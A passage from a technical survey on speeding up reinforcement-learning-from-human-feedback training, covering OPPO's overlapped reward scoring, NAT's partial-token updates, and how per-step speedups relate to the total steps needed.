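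*OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and has the reward model start processing a response before the policy has finished it. While the policy writes one piece, the reward model processes the previous piece and caches the results, so only the last piece is left to process when the policy finishes. The score doesn't change, because the reward model is causal and later tokens can't affect the cached results. Pieces of about 500 tokens worked best. With 100 tokens, the GPUs lost time switching between models, and with 1,000 or more, less of the work overlapped.

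OPPO also starts a few extra prompts in each step and carries the unfinished responses over to the next. The table compares how many minutes OPPO and the PPO implementation in the open-source library TRL take to reach the same reward on questions from Stack Exchange.

| Method | 7-billion-parameter policy | 3-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO in TRL | 4,200 | 13,000 |
| Scoring in pieces | 3,500 | 10,000 |
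| Carrying over long responses | 2,700 | 6,300 |
| Both | 2,300 | 5,200 |

Scoring in pieces gives a speedup of 1.2 to 1.3 times, and most of the remaining speedup comes from not waiting for long responses. The speedup also depends on the baseline. OPPO's steps were 1.26 times as fast as those of veRL, which is faster than TRL, and 1.10 times as fast as those of AReaL, which lets generation and training run at the same time.

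Overlapping a stage with another can save at most the time that stage takes. If scoring takes 7% of a step, overlapping it completely makes the step 1.08 times as fast. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) notes that overlap helps less with GRPO, which has no critic and often no reward model. Overlap helps more when the judge is slow. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, an overlapped step takes as long as the slower of generation and scoring, plus the update. The step then falls from 115 seconds to 75 with the original judge, and to 55 with the lighter one.

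### Updating on only some of the tokens

The update can also leave out tokens, although the reward still needs the whole response. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, call their method NAT. It gives each token a probability $p_t$ of taking part in the update and divides the loss $\ell_t$ of each selected token by that probability:

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{m_t}{p_t}\, \ell_t,$$

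where $m_t$ is 1 for selected tokens and 0 for the others. A token selected half of the time counts double, so the average update stays the same. This holds for any token losses, including ones with a different advantage for each token.

Selecting scattered tokens saves little, because the model must still process all the text before each of them. NAT's better version cuts each response at a random point and trains on the part before the cut. Every cut from token 100 onwards is equally likely, so the update uses a little over half of the tokens on average. Late tokens are rarely included and get large weights when they are, which adds noise. In a 1,000-token response, the last token is included in one of every 901 updates on average, with a weight of 901.

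The table shows results for GRPO training of Qwen3-8B, averaged over five runs.

| Tokens in the update | Peak memory | Update time | Whole step | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47.7 GB | 312 s | 628 s | 76.8% |
| Scattered half | 47.8 GB | 312 s | 632 s | 76.8% |
| Up to a random cut | 39.2 GB | 220 s | 401 s | 76.4% |
| Always the first half | 33.8 GB | 183 s | 365 s | 63.3% |

Always training on the first half of each response is fastest, but the model never trains on the end, where the answer is, and accuracy drops sharply. The random cut keeps accuracy nearly unchanged here. The evidence is weaker for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, whose accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 25.9% to 17.0%, but results varied so much between runs that the confidence intervals overlap.

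Each step became 227 seconds (36%) shorter, but only 91 of those seconds came from the update. The other 136 came from generation, which the method doesn't affect. Perhaps the trained model wrote shorter responses. If generation had taken as long as before, the step would have been only 15% shorter.

### Time per step and number of steps

All these speedups apply to single steps, but a developer needs the whole run to be efficient. Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the cost of reaching a given quality, which depends on both the time per step and the number of steps. A token reward that makes each step 7% longer saves time if the policy needs at least 7% fewer steps. If it makes each step five times as long, it saves time only if the policy needs less than a fifth of the steps.

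Few studies measure both how fast training runs and how much generation it needs. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compare, 50 have reported gains only in execution speed, 17 only in the amount of generation needed for the same learning, and 12 in both. OPPO's reward rose at almost the same rate per step as ordinary PPO's, so its gain came from shorter steps. Letting generation run ahead of the updates can harm learning in ways that speed measurements miss. Yan and colleagues found that training on responses from a policy five updates old slowed progress per step and left the final model worse.

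With denser rewards, RTO matched PPO using an eighth of the data. This suggests a large saving, since its extra model adds only one pass per response, but the saving is in data rather than time, and that model must first be trained with DPO. VinePPO provides the clearest measurement of both data and time. Its rollouts made each iteration longer, but it reached PPO's best accuracy with as few as a ninth of the updates and in as little as a third of the time.
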